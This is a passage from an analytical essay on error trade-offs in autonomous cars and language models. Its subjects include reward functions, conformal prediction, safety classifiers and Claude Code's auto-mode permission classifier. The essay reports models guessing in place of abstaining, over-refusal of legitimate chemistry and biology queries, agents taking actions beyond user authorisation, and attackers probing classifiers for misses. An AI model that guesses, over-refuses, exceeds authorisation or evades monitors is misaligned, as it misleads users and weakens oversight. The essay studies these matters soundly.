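*Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) can also shift the car sideways within its lane, but it assumes pedestrians move no faster than 2 metres a second, which covers a brisk walk. After a second and a half, a child running at 3 metres a second will be 1.5 metres beyond the furthest position the model allows. The belief assigns a running child zero probability, so the planner treats the child like a detection that fell below a threshold.

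Another common shortcut replaces the full belief with a few hundred sampled possibilities. If the planner draws 500 samples, a pedestrian with a 0.3 per cent probability of being present will be missing from all of them 22 per cent of the time, although in the example above the car should slow for her. Engineers can sample dangerous possibilities more often and correct for the oversampling afterwards, but they must first specify which possibilities are dangerous.

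Hardware sets the limit on computing time, and faster chips will relax it, but designers still choose what to leave out to stay within it. That choice works like a detection threshold, but it is made in the part of the system that was supposed to have no threshold.

### Choices that come before any probability

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas applied the argument to the work scientists do before they have a hypothesis to accept. Her main case is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave groups of 50 female rats different doses for two years and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists have since re-examined the liver slides twice, and each examination produced different tumour counts. In the second re-examination, in 1990, seven pathologists disagreed about the borderline cases and settled them by majority vote.

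A pathologist who classes every doubtful growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer than it may be, and classing them all as cancer has the opposite effect. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count. The resulting probability of cancer doesn't show how doubtful growths were classed, so people who see only that probability can't correct for the pathologists' choices.

Douglas also points out that a study of this size cannot detect an effect that occurs in one rat in 100. With 50 rats, there is a 60 per cent chance that none would show it. Scientists therefore have to assume either that a safe dose exists or that every dose carries some risk, which shrinks with the dose. Countries that assumed a safe dose have allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

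People who label training images for self-driving cars also face borderline cases, such as a leg below a car door or a grey shape that could be a child or a bollard. If their instructions are to leave anything doubtful unlabelled, the network learns to give such shapes a low probability of being a person. Its probabilities may then match the labels perfectly and still be too low for the people who were left unlabelled. The choice of classes has a similar effect, because a network cannot assign a probability to a kind of object that has no label.

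Douglas limits the role of values in these judgments. The consequences of error hardly matter when there is almost no chance of error, and wanting something to be true is never evidence for it. On her view, an engineer may not raise the probability assigned to a pedestrian because pedestrians are important, but may consider their importance when deciding which labelling mistakes to guard against.

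### Costs inside the training loss

In machine learning, value judgments can enter more directly, through training. A network learns by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce a *loss*, a score for how wrong its outputs are on the training data. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, considers a program that sorts a bank's loan applicants into low and high risk. A cautious bank sets a higher penalty for accepting a bad customer, while a bolder bank sets a higher penalty for rejecting a good one. Training on the same records with these different penalties produces different programs. Karaca concludes, against Jeffrey, that value judgments are involved in building such a program, not only in using it.

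Jeffrey has a good reply to Karaca's example, in which the program outputs only "accept" or "reject". The bank could instead train a program without unequal costs to output probabilities, and apply the costs afterwards.

A short calculation shows how much this reply achieves. Suppose engineers use the usual logarithmic loss but multiply it by *w* whenever a pedestrian is really there. For an input where the true probability is *p*, the output *q* that minimises the expected loss is

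$$q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

If *w* is 10, the network outputs 53 per cent for a pedestrian whose true probability is 10 per cent. A threshold of 0.5 on that output is equivalent to one of 9 per cent on the true probability, so the engineers have lowered the effective threshold without changing its setting. If the planner treats the 53 per cent as the true probability and then does its own weighing of harms, it counts the harm of a miss twice. But a planner that has been given *w* can reverse the formula and recover the 10 per cent exactly. For a network that learns perfectly, then, Jeffrey is right that weighing the harms can wait until the planner chooses an action.

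No real network learns perfectly, and the choice of loss influences which probabilities it estimates well. Logarithmic loss and squared error are both lowest on average when a network outputs the true probability, but they penalise mistakes differently. For example, one network might output 0.1 per cent when the truth is 1 per cent, and another 40 per cent when the truth is 50. Squared error penalises the second mistake 123 times as heavily as the first, while logarithmic loss penalises it only about one and a half times as heavily. For a car the first mistake is usually worse, because it would brake hard at either 40 or 50 per cent but might slow at 1 per cent and not at 0.1. Engineers who choose squared error for its simplicity may therefore get a network that is least reliable about faint evidence of people.

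Not everything in machine learning is a value judgment. Karaca accepts that measuring how well a program fits a given set of test data is purely factual, although choosing the test data is not. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg examines the argument that learning algorithms must involve values because many different models fit the same data. He finds parts of it hasty, since engineers often have good reasons for a choice that concern only accuracy, but he also finds that acting on those reasons inevitably involves other judgments. Johnson (2024), whose argument he discusses, compares a program that turns on an office light when it recognises a human shape with one that keeps a car from hitting people. The designers of the light can accept lower accuracy because its errors do less harm.

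### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

A planner needs calibrated probabilities, but calibration on average is not enough. Suppose a network gives each of 10,000 detected shapes a 10 per cent probability of being a person, and 1,000 of them are people. The network is perfectly calibrated at that level. But suppose also that 9,000 of the shapes are adult-sized and 1,000 are child-sized. If 8 per cent of the adult-sized shapes are people, then so are 28 per cent of the child-sized ones, nearly three times the stated figure. Engineers will find this error only if they check child-sized shapes separately. They can't check every possible group, because the groups soon become too small to measure, so they have to choose which ones to check.

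The usual fix for overconfidence is *temperature scaling*. Engineers divide the logarithm of the odds behind each output by a constant, chosen so that the outputs match the observed frequencies in held-out examples. A constant of 2 turns 99 per cent into 91. The fix works for scenes like the held-out ones. If those came from Phoenix, it isn't guaranteed to work in snow, where the network may be just as confident.

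Unfamiliar scenes involve a different kind of uncertainty from blurred ones. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the data. If a distant figure covers only six pixels, for example, no amount of training would reveal who it is. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more training data reduces it. A network may be uncertain about a close, sharp figure in a mascot costume because its training data included no such costumes.

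An *ensemble* helps to distinguish uncertainty caused by noisy data from uncertainty caused by gaps in what a network has learned. Engineers train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and compare their outputs. If five networks all give a shape a 50 per cent chance of being a person, the data are probably noisy. If they give 2, 2, 50, 98 and 98 per cent, the average is still 50, but the networks have learned different things and at least some of their estimates are unreliable. Agreement doesn't rule out gaps, because networks trained on the same images tend to share them.

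The planner then needs a rule for combining estimates that disagree. Suppose four networks put the chance of a pedestrian behind the van at 1 per cent and the fifth puts it at 20. The average is 4.8 per cent, and with the costs used earlier the car should slow and look again. If the engineers have it use the highest estimate instead, it should brake hard. Bayesian theory supports a weighted average, but the engineers must then give each network a prior weight, and in an unfamiliar scene they have little evidence for choosing one. If they choose the average over the highest estimate, they accept more misses in exchange for fewer needless stops.

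### Hedged reports and conformal prediction

If exact probabilities are unreliable, a perception system could report weaker claims. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) recommends that scientists do this by giving a range instead of a figure, showing results from several models, or stating what would follow under each assumption. The paper cites guidance for contributors to Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, which distinguishes six levels of knowledge. At the highest level, scientists give a full probability distribution, and at the lowest they report that they understand the process poorly.

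Douglas objected in a later book that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that somebody must judge whether such an error would matter. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic. If necessary, he argues, they can admit complete ignorance, which carries no practical risk of error.

This seems right for a written report, but it works much less well for a car, because the weakest claims are true almost everywhere. For example, somebody may be behind any parked van. A planner that receives only that statement must either ignore it or prepare for the worst, which would mean driving at walking pace past every van. Betz acknowledges that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty, but he treats this as a practical obstacle that leaves the ideal intact. Software that must act several times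 a second will always face that obstacle.

Betz defends hedging partly on democratic grounds, arguing that elected institutions should set a society's goals and that experts should not settle them within their findings. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* similarly defends hedging when an unhedged claim depends on standards that people do not widely share. This concern applies to autonomous cars because most pedestrians have never agreed to a developer's standards. But the same company usually controls both perception and planning, so moving a value judgment from perception to planning makes it easier to find without giving the public any say in it.

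*Conformal prediction* turns hedging into an algorithm. Instead of one label, the software outputs a set of labels that should contain the true one with a chosen frequency, say 95 per cent. With 999 held-out examples, the procedure is:

1. For each example, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true label.
2. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest. Suppose it is 0.92.
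3. For a new object, output every label whose own score is no higher than that, which here means every label with a probability of at least 8 per cent.

If the network gives an object a probability of 88 per cent for "road", 9 for "pedestrian" and 3 for "cyclist", the output is "road or pedestrian". The 95 per cent guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as the new scenes come from the same mixture as the held-out ones.

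Someone still has to choose the 95 per cent coverage level, which is another threshold. At 90 per cent, the procedure uses the 900th smallest score, and if that score is 0.85, the set shrinks to "road" and no longer includes "pedestrian". The guarantee also applies only on average. If pedestrians make up 2 per cent of cases, the software could leave out the right label for every one of them and still reach 95 per cent overall. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a separate guarantee for each class, but they must then choose the classes and a level for each. If they set a higher level for pedestrians than for traffic cones, they are judging how bad each miss would be.

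### Driving policies without thresholds

The newest systems have fewer thresholds. Waymo's large learned model passes along much of the evidence as embeddings, alongside the list of objects. Other developers train a single network to turn camera images into a path or into steering and braking commands. Such a network, called a *learned policy*, contains no number that determines when a faint shape counts as a pedestrian, so the trade-off has to come from its training.

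Many driving policies are first trained to imitate human drivers. Suppose that at a certain kind of parked van, 90 per cent of the recorded drivers continue at 50 km/h and 10 per cent slow to 30. If a policy can't distinguish the cases where drivers slow from those where they don't, and is trained to minimise squared error, it will pass the van at the mean speed, 48 km/h. If it is trained to minimise absolute error, it will pass at the median, 50. If the engineers use squared error but include five copies of each recording in which the driver slows, it will pass at about 43. The engineers haven't written down how much risk to a hidden pedestrian is acceptable, but their choice of loss function and recordings determines how fast the car will be going if one steps out.

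Developers also train policies by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries out actions, usually in simulation, and learns to collect as much reward as possible. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) gives its reward figures in full. They belong to a POMDP planner, but the same function could train a policy:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
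| The car reaches the end of its path | +100 |
| It fails to yield at the crosswalk | −50 |
| It drives too fast past the obstruction | −5 |

Taken by themselves, these figures make reaching the end of the path worth twice as much as yielding. Whether the car should yield then depends heavily on how much later rewards are discounted. Suppose that each time step reduces their value by 5 per cent, an assumed figure, and ignore both the speeding penalty and the short drive after the crosswalk. If yielding delays the car by one step, it loses 5 points, so it should yield when the probability of a pedestrian is above 10 per cent. A four-step delay loses 18.5 points and raises that threshold to 37 per cent. A 14-step delay loses more than 50 points, so the car scores higher by driving on even when it is certain that somebody is crossing.

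The paper's car may not behave this way, since its discount factor and delays may be different. But a setting that looks like a technical detail can determine how much evidence of a pedestrian the car needs before it gives way. Comfort terms have a similar effect. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* penalises acceleration and steering to avoid "too many interventions", and each penalty raises the probability at which intervening becomes worthwhile.

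Generative world models such as Wayve's GAIA-2 and Nvidia's Cosmos, both from 2025, produce video of driving scenes that developers can use to train and test policies. The simplest version of such a model learns by predicting the next frame, and its loss is the average error over all pixels. A pedestrian 50 pixels tall and 20 wide fills about one two-thousandth of a high-definition image. Unless the engineers give people extra weight, the model can lower its loss more by predicting the road surface slightly better than by predicting the pedestrian correctly. Real systems compress the image first and use more elaborate losses, but they also need some measure of which errors matter.

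A policy trained in a world model also learns how often things happen there. If children rarely run out from behind vans in the generated scenes, the policy will learn to pass vans quickly. If engineers generate more scenes in which children run out, the policy will become slower and more cautious. If they match the frequency on real roads, which seems neutral, the event may be too rare for the policy to learn from. Whatever proportion they choose affects both how fast the car passes a van and what happens to a child who runs out from behind it.

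## The same thresholds in language models

Language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, make similar decisions. A model can answer a question or reply that it doesn't know, help with a request or refuse it, and run a command or ask its user first. Detection theory applies to all three decisions, though less exactly than to braking.

### Answering or abstaining

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

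Kalai and colleagues partly blame language models' tendency to guess when unsure on how developers test them. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore raises its expected score by guessing, however weak its evidence. A random guess at a birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, so developers who choose between models by these scores tend to choose the ones that guess.

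Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is worthwhile when this expression is positive. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2, and one with a 70 per cent chance has an expected score of −0.2.

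This penalty is the implied cost ratio from detection theory. If abstaining is equivalent to braking, then giving a wrong answer is a miss and withholding a right one is a false alarm. A penalty of 3 makes a miss three times as bad as a false alarm. Ordinary grading sets the ratio to zero, because a model loses a point by withholding a right answer but loses nothing by giving a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

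Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini, but any penalty for wrong answers above about 0.08 reverses the ranking. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer is at least a tenth as bad as withholding a right one should therefore prefer GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 per cent right and o4-mini 20.2, so o4-mini's earlier lead came from its lower threshold for answering, not from greater knowledge.

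Accuracy scores can also discourage improvements. The researchers had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Its scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 per cent of questions, but right answers also fell, from 49 to 42 per cent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

A model has a threshold even if nobody states one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, tended to abstain when its confidence was below 38.6 per cent. Its implied cost ratio on the questions tested was 0.63, so it behaved as if withholding a right answer were worse than giving a wrong one. Probably nobody at Google chose that figure.

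Stating a threshold in the question may not change the one the model uses. Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have raised it. Even when Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was right, the threshold had little effect on whether they abstained. Larger models may do better, but a high abstention rate is not enough to show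 that a model's abstentions depend on the stakes.

Moon also estimated the probability separately and applied the threshold outside the model. This guarantees that a higher threshold never produces more answers, but it depends on calibration. When Moon calibrated the estimates on one set of questions and used them on another, the method scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than adding the "I abstain" line did.

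### Blocking dangerous requests

Developers also run separate classifiers that check conversations for dangerous content, such as help with making weapons. Here a miss is a dangerous request that gets through, and a false alarm is a harmless one that the classifier blocks. Engineers do set thresholds for these classifiers.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that Anthropic's newer system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for the 2025 version. That is 500 refusals per million exchanges instead of 3,800. During development they followed the usual practice of fixing one error rate and reducing the other. They set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1 per cent of a public collection of chats, then measured how well it resisted attack.

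The value judgment in that 0.1 per cent depends on how rare dangerous exchanges are. If one exchange in 100,000 is dangerous and the classifier catches every one, it blocks 99 harmless exchanges for each dangerous one. That makes sense only if a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If one exchange in ten million is dangerous, the figure is 9,999.

Cunningham and colleagues measured misses by how often testers found a serious weakness. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older design and two in 226,000 against a new one. The difference could easily be chance because they found so few weaknesses, though a third design had about the same rate as the second, with five in 569,000. The final system had the fewest refusals and the strongest resistance to attack, so Anthropic had improved the detector and not merely moved its threshold.

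Wrongful refusals fall unevenly across users, which an average refusal rate does not show. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the earlier system wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of chemistry questions from a general exam but 26 per cent of those from a graduate-level one. Working chemists therefore face far more false alarms than most users. Larger classifiers reduced these errors at the same level of protection, so much of the burden came from the classifiers' limited ability. Most of the people a miss would harm are not users and, like pedestrians, had no part in setting the threshold.

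Outside researchers sometimes measure both errors together. *BioFirewall* (2026) gives the rates at which three Anthropic models refused to engage when asked to screen biological sequences:

| Model | Refused toxins | Refused benign sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

If we count a refusal as an alarm, d′ is about 1.3 for Sonnet 5 and 2.2 for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was therefore better at telling toxins from benign sequences, and a difference in threshold alone would not explain the gap between the models.

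OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the cybersecurity safeguards for its Sol model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. Either better detection or a lower threshold could produce this increase. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can inconvenience harmless users and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

That retry is a middle course, like slowing down for a possible pedestrian. OpenAI introduced another for GPT-5, called safe-completions, which trains the model to give as much help as its safety policy allows instead of either answering in full or refusing. For example, the model might give a general explanation without usable detail.

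### Asking before acting

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can run commands on a user's computer. It originally asked for permission before running most of them, and users approved 93 per cent of its requests. In "auto mode" a classifier decides instead, and here a miss is a dangerous action that it allows. A quick first stage looks for anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates:

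| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. With the first stage alone, the classifier would block about 849 harmless actions and allow 0.66 dangerous ones on average. With both stages, it would block 40 and allow 1.7, and there would be an 84 per cent chance that at least one dangerous action went ahead.

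Adding the second stage therefore avoids about 780 needless blocks for each extra dangerous action it allows. On these assumptions, the stage is worthwhile if a dangerous action is less than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the figure rises to about 7,800. Anthropic's log of past incidents includes an attempt to alter a live company database, which could well be worse than 780 needless blocks.

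A needless block usually does little harm, because the agent tries another way. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a human has to step in. The agent would reach 20 needless blocks after about 235 harmless actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. Each false alarm therefore does more harm when there are many of them, which the simple threshold formula leaves out.

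The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. Anthropic considers the system an improvement for people who had turned permission requests off, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

Few people seem to review an AI agent's requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among routine ones. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of the dangerous requests, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, but the decline resembles the complacency that the NTSB described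 in Tempe.

OpenAI's system card reports how reliably its models ask for confirmation while operating a computer. Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.93 for a general category. If these scores are the shares of necessary confirmations that the model asked for, its chance of missing at least one in 50 is 64 per cent for transactions and 97 per cent for the general category. The results don't include how often the model asked needlessly, and a model that asked before every click would get a perfect score.

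OpenAI gave earlier models extra cautious instructions to protect users' files, but it trained GPT-5.6 to work more independently without them. The score for not overwriting a user's changes fell from 0.88 for GPT-5.5 to 0.83 for Sol, while the score for finishing the task without overwriting anything stayed at 0.44. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

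### Where the comparison with cars weakens

Unlike pedestrians facing a self-driving car, some people study a classifier to find out what it misses. An ROC curve is reliable only if hazards produce a stable spread of scores, but attackers look for requests that score low and can reuse any method that works. A published miss rate therefore describes a classifier's performance against particular attackers at a particular time. The safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial attacks. Anthropic used the results to strengthen it, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic warns that neither the attacks nor the 7 per cent represents ordinary use.

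Harm is also harder to estimate for language models. An invented meaning for an acronym does little damage, as Kalai and colleagues point out, but an invented capacity limit for a lift could kill people, and a limit that is too high is worse than one that is too low. The same model may answer both questions with no information about who will rely on the answers. Kalai and colleagues considered it impractical to base penalties on real harm and accepted that the stated thresholds might be arbitrary. Their tests can therefore measure whether a model follows a threshold, but somebody else must decide which threshold is right. Weapons have no equivalent of crash statistics for estimating the harm caused by a miss.

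Errors are harder to identify in language models than in cars. After a car brakes, a recording usually shows whether anyone was in the road, but a refused question doesn't reveal what the user would have done with the answer. Anthropic had only 52 real cases because a model must first attempt something dangerous in ordinary work, and somebody must then notice and label it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Consent is often unclear even to people. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on their own machine.

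*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode allowed 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and blocked about 20 per cent of the others. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with human checks, so these rates depend partly on that model's judgment of what the user meant.

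Even with agreed labels, researchers must decide what counts as detecting a hazard. *BioFirewall* notes that a model can refuse to look at a toxin without having recognised it. The measured detection rate changes by a factor of about ten depending on whether researchers count such refusals as detections or exclude them from the calculation.

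## How to measure the trade-off a system makes

In most of the cases so far, a crash, a recall or a published error rate made it possible to work out the trade-off. A *trade-off audit* is a deliberate attempt to determine, from a system's settings or behaviour, how it weights one kind of error against another. The methods differ in the access they need and the ways they can go wrong.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it gives | How it can mislead |
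|---|---|---|---|
| List the settings | Code, configuration files, maps, design records | Each threshold, timer, cut-off and default, with its stated reason | Learned trade-offs have no line in the code |
| Sweep a setting | A simulator or recorded drives | Harm and needless interventions at each value | Recorded traffic doesn't react, and settings interact |
| Find indifference points | The reward or cost function | The crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked | The answer depends on assumed trips and time limits |
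| Infer costs from decisions | Many decisions, with the true chance of a hazard in each | The implied cost ratio, or how many times worse a miss counts than a false alarm | Mistaken beliefs look like values |
| Score errors through a planner | Labelled scenes and a planner | Which perception errors change the driving | Another planner gives other scores |
| Repeat by group | Any of the above, with labels for the people affected | Who bears each error | Small groups supply few cases |

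### Listing the settings

The auditor writes down every number or default that can trigger, delay or prevent an action. Each entry should give the value, how raising it affects misses and false alarms, who is exposed to each error, and the designers' reason for choosing it. The entry for Uber's one-second suppression rule would give the company's reason, which was that false detections might cause extreme manoeuvres. The auditor would leave the frequency of false detections blank, and should measure such missing values next.

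Many entries will not even include a reason. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications on driving software trained by reinforcement learning and examines the reward functions of ten in detail. Only one of the ten thoroughly described its rewards, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive. The reviewers had to write to the researchers for details of the other nine. All eight teams that explained how they chose their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the software drove acceptably. A reward function chosen this way still trades crashes against progress at some rate, but its designers may not know what that rate is.

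If a learned policy drives the vehicle, the list should also include the training loss, the weights on different events and the mix of training scenes, because these set the trade-off that a threshold would otherwise set. A complete list may have hundreds of entries, and it does not show which of them matter.

### Sweeping a setting

To find out how much a setting matters, the auditor reruns the same scenes with different values for that setting and counts the results. According to *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a false alarm may lead to an emergency stop and a missed detection to too little braking, but how often either causes a failure of the whole vehicle depends on the traffic around it. The auditor should therefore count injuries and needless stops, not just perception errors.

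Suppose a sweep of the delay before hard braking gives these invented results per million kilometres. The injuries include any that needless stops cause.

| Delay | Needless hard stops | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 seconds | 150 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 seconds | 60 | 1.6 |
| 1 second | 40 | 3.0 |

Introducing a delay of 0.2 seconds avoids 2,500 needless stops for each extra injury. Lengthening the delay from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds avoids another 180 stops for each further injury, and lengthening it from 0.5 seconds to one second avoids only 14. A company that knew these figures and chose 0.5 seconds would be treating a serious injury as worse than 14 needless stops but less bad than 180. If it chose one second, it would be treating an injury as less bad than 14 needless stops.

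Replaying recorded drives takes few resources, but the recording stops being valid once the car behaves differently than it did in the original drive. If the car now brakes earlier, a recorded driver who was following at a safe distance won't react and will drive through the back of it. A simulator can make the other driver react, but the reaction is only as realistic as the simulator's model of drivers. Real emergencies are also rare, so the auditor has to generate them and weight the results by how often they happen on the road, which may be poorly known.

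Settings also interact, as the delay and the jerk limit did in Tempe, so varying them one at a time can give misleading results. Testing every combination of ten settings with five values each would take almost ten million runs of each scene. Testing the settings in pairs would take 1,125 runs, which is feasible but would miss an effect that depends on three settings.

### Crash rates that a reward function accepts

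With access to the reward function, an auditor can find a trade-off without running the car at all. Knox and colleagues compare three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. If *G* is the total reward for a drive, they look for the success rate *p* at which driving and staying parked score the same:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

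One of the functions trains a car to cross an intersection where other vehicles may be hidden. It gives 1 point for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful crossing scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit scores −1. The equation then gives a *p* of 0.835. Driving therefore scores better than waiting even if the car crashes on almost one crossing in six, or once every 0.11 kilometres.

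Nine of the ten functions allowed a comparison between a drive that ended in a crash and staying parked. Seven gave the crash a higher score, so under those functions driving would score better than staying parked at any crash rate. In one of the seven, the penalty for a collision equalled the reward for about a fifth of a second of driving at 18 km/h. Under the strictest of the nine, driving and staying parked scored equally at one collision every 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues compared the results with estimated crash rates for American drivers. Under all nine functions, driving would score better than staying parked even at the crash rate of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest function's break-even rate was about 2,000 times that driver's rate per kilometre.

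By that comparison, the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision. The intersection function's collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to make even that level of safety the minimum.

The functions came from research projects, one of them built on a racing video game, and are not evidence of what companies put on the road. One practical argument for small penalties is that a system that loses heavily for every crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that engineers can start with a small penalty and raise it to the value they intend as the driving improves.

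The exact crash rates depend on assumptions about speed, distance and time. If waiting at the intersection scored 0 instead of −1, the break-even rate would be one collision every 0.26 kilometres instead of every 0.11, but the function would still tolerate far too many collisions.

### What avoiding a needless stop must be worth

To set such penalties properly, a designer has to compare deaths with delays and frights. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all three in money. Designers can use the same idea to quickly test an action-suppression rule.

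Suppose a rule delays hard braking, and that it meets 1,000 false emergencies for every real one. In the real one, the delay raises somebody's chance of death by 0.3. Assume that it prevents all 1,000 needless stops, and let *b* be the value of avoiding one of them, measured in deaths. The rule breaks even when

$$1{,}000\,b = 0.3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b = 0.0003$$

American regulators convert deaths to money with the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets it at 14.2 million dollars for analyses with a base year of 2025, equivalent to paying 142 dollars to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death. At that value, avoiding each needless stop would have to be worth 4,260 dollars.

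| False emergencies per real one | Break-even value of avoiding one stop, in deaths | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 426,000 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 42,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 4,260 |
| 10,000 | 0.00003 | 426 |
| 100,000 | 0.000003 | 43 |

Hardly any passenger would pay 4,260 dollars to avoid one needless stop, so at 1,000 false emergencies per real one, the rule makes sense only if needless stops often hurt people. Suppose one in 500 causes a rear-end collision with 50,000 dollars' worth of injury and damage, and passengers would pay 10 dollars to avoid the fright. Avoiding a needless stop is then worth 110 dollars, and the rule breaks even at about 39,000 false emergencies per real one. If the rule prevented only half of the needless stops, the break-even ratio would double.

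The value of a statistical life affects the break-even value much less than the false-alarm ratio does. Using the department's 2012 figure of 9.1 million dollars would lower the break-even value at 1,000 to one from 4,260 to 2,730 dollars, while a tenfold change in the ratio changes it tenfold. A developer that has never measured the ratio can't know which row of the table applies to its system. The calculation also doesn't show whether the people who gain are the people at risk.

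### Inferring costs from decisions

When the reward function is secret or does not exist, the auditor can infer the trade-off from the system's decisions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyses a method for doing this called *inverse decision theory*. Somebody sees evidence and makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If a false positive has a loss of *c* and a false negative has a loss of 1 − *c*, the best rule is to say yes whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*. An auditor can therefore sort the decisions by probability and estimate *c* as the point where they switch from no to yes. The decisions then imply that a false negative is (1 − *c*)/*c* times as bad as a false positive.

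Only uncertain cases show where a system switches from one action to another. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who had tested negative on a perfectly accurate test, but people who weigh liberty and public health differently will disagree about a traveller with some symptoms and no test. Similarly, watching a car drive along an empty road or stop for a pedestrian in plain view tells us almost nothing about its trade-off, because almost any weighting would produce the same action. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if every case is certain, *c* can't be found from any number of decisions.

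They also calculate how many decisions are enough. Suppose the auditor wants to find *c* to within a margin ε, and accepts a chance δ of failing. If a share *s* of cases has a probability within ε above *c*, and at least as many lie within ε below it, the number needed is

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{s}$$

For 95 per cent confidence, the auditor needs about 3.7 divided by *s* decisions, where *s* is the share of decisions that falls in each band. If that share is one in 10,000 in ordinary driving, the auditor needs about 37,000 decisions. Staged scenes that raise it to one in ten would reduce the number to 37. A car's threshold may be low, however, and the margin must then be very small, because locating a threshold of 1 per cent to within half a percentage point still leaves the implied cost ratio between 66 and 199.

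The method makes several assumptions:

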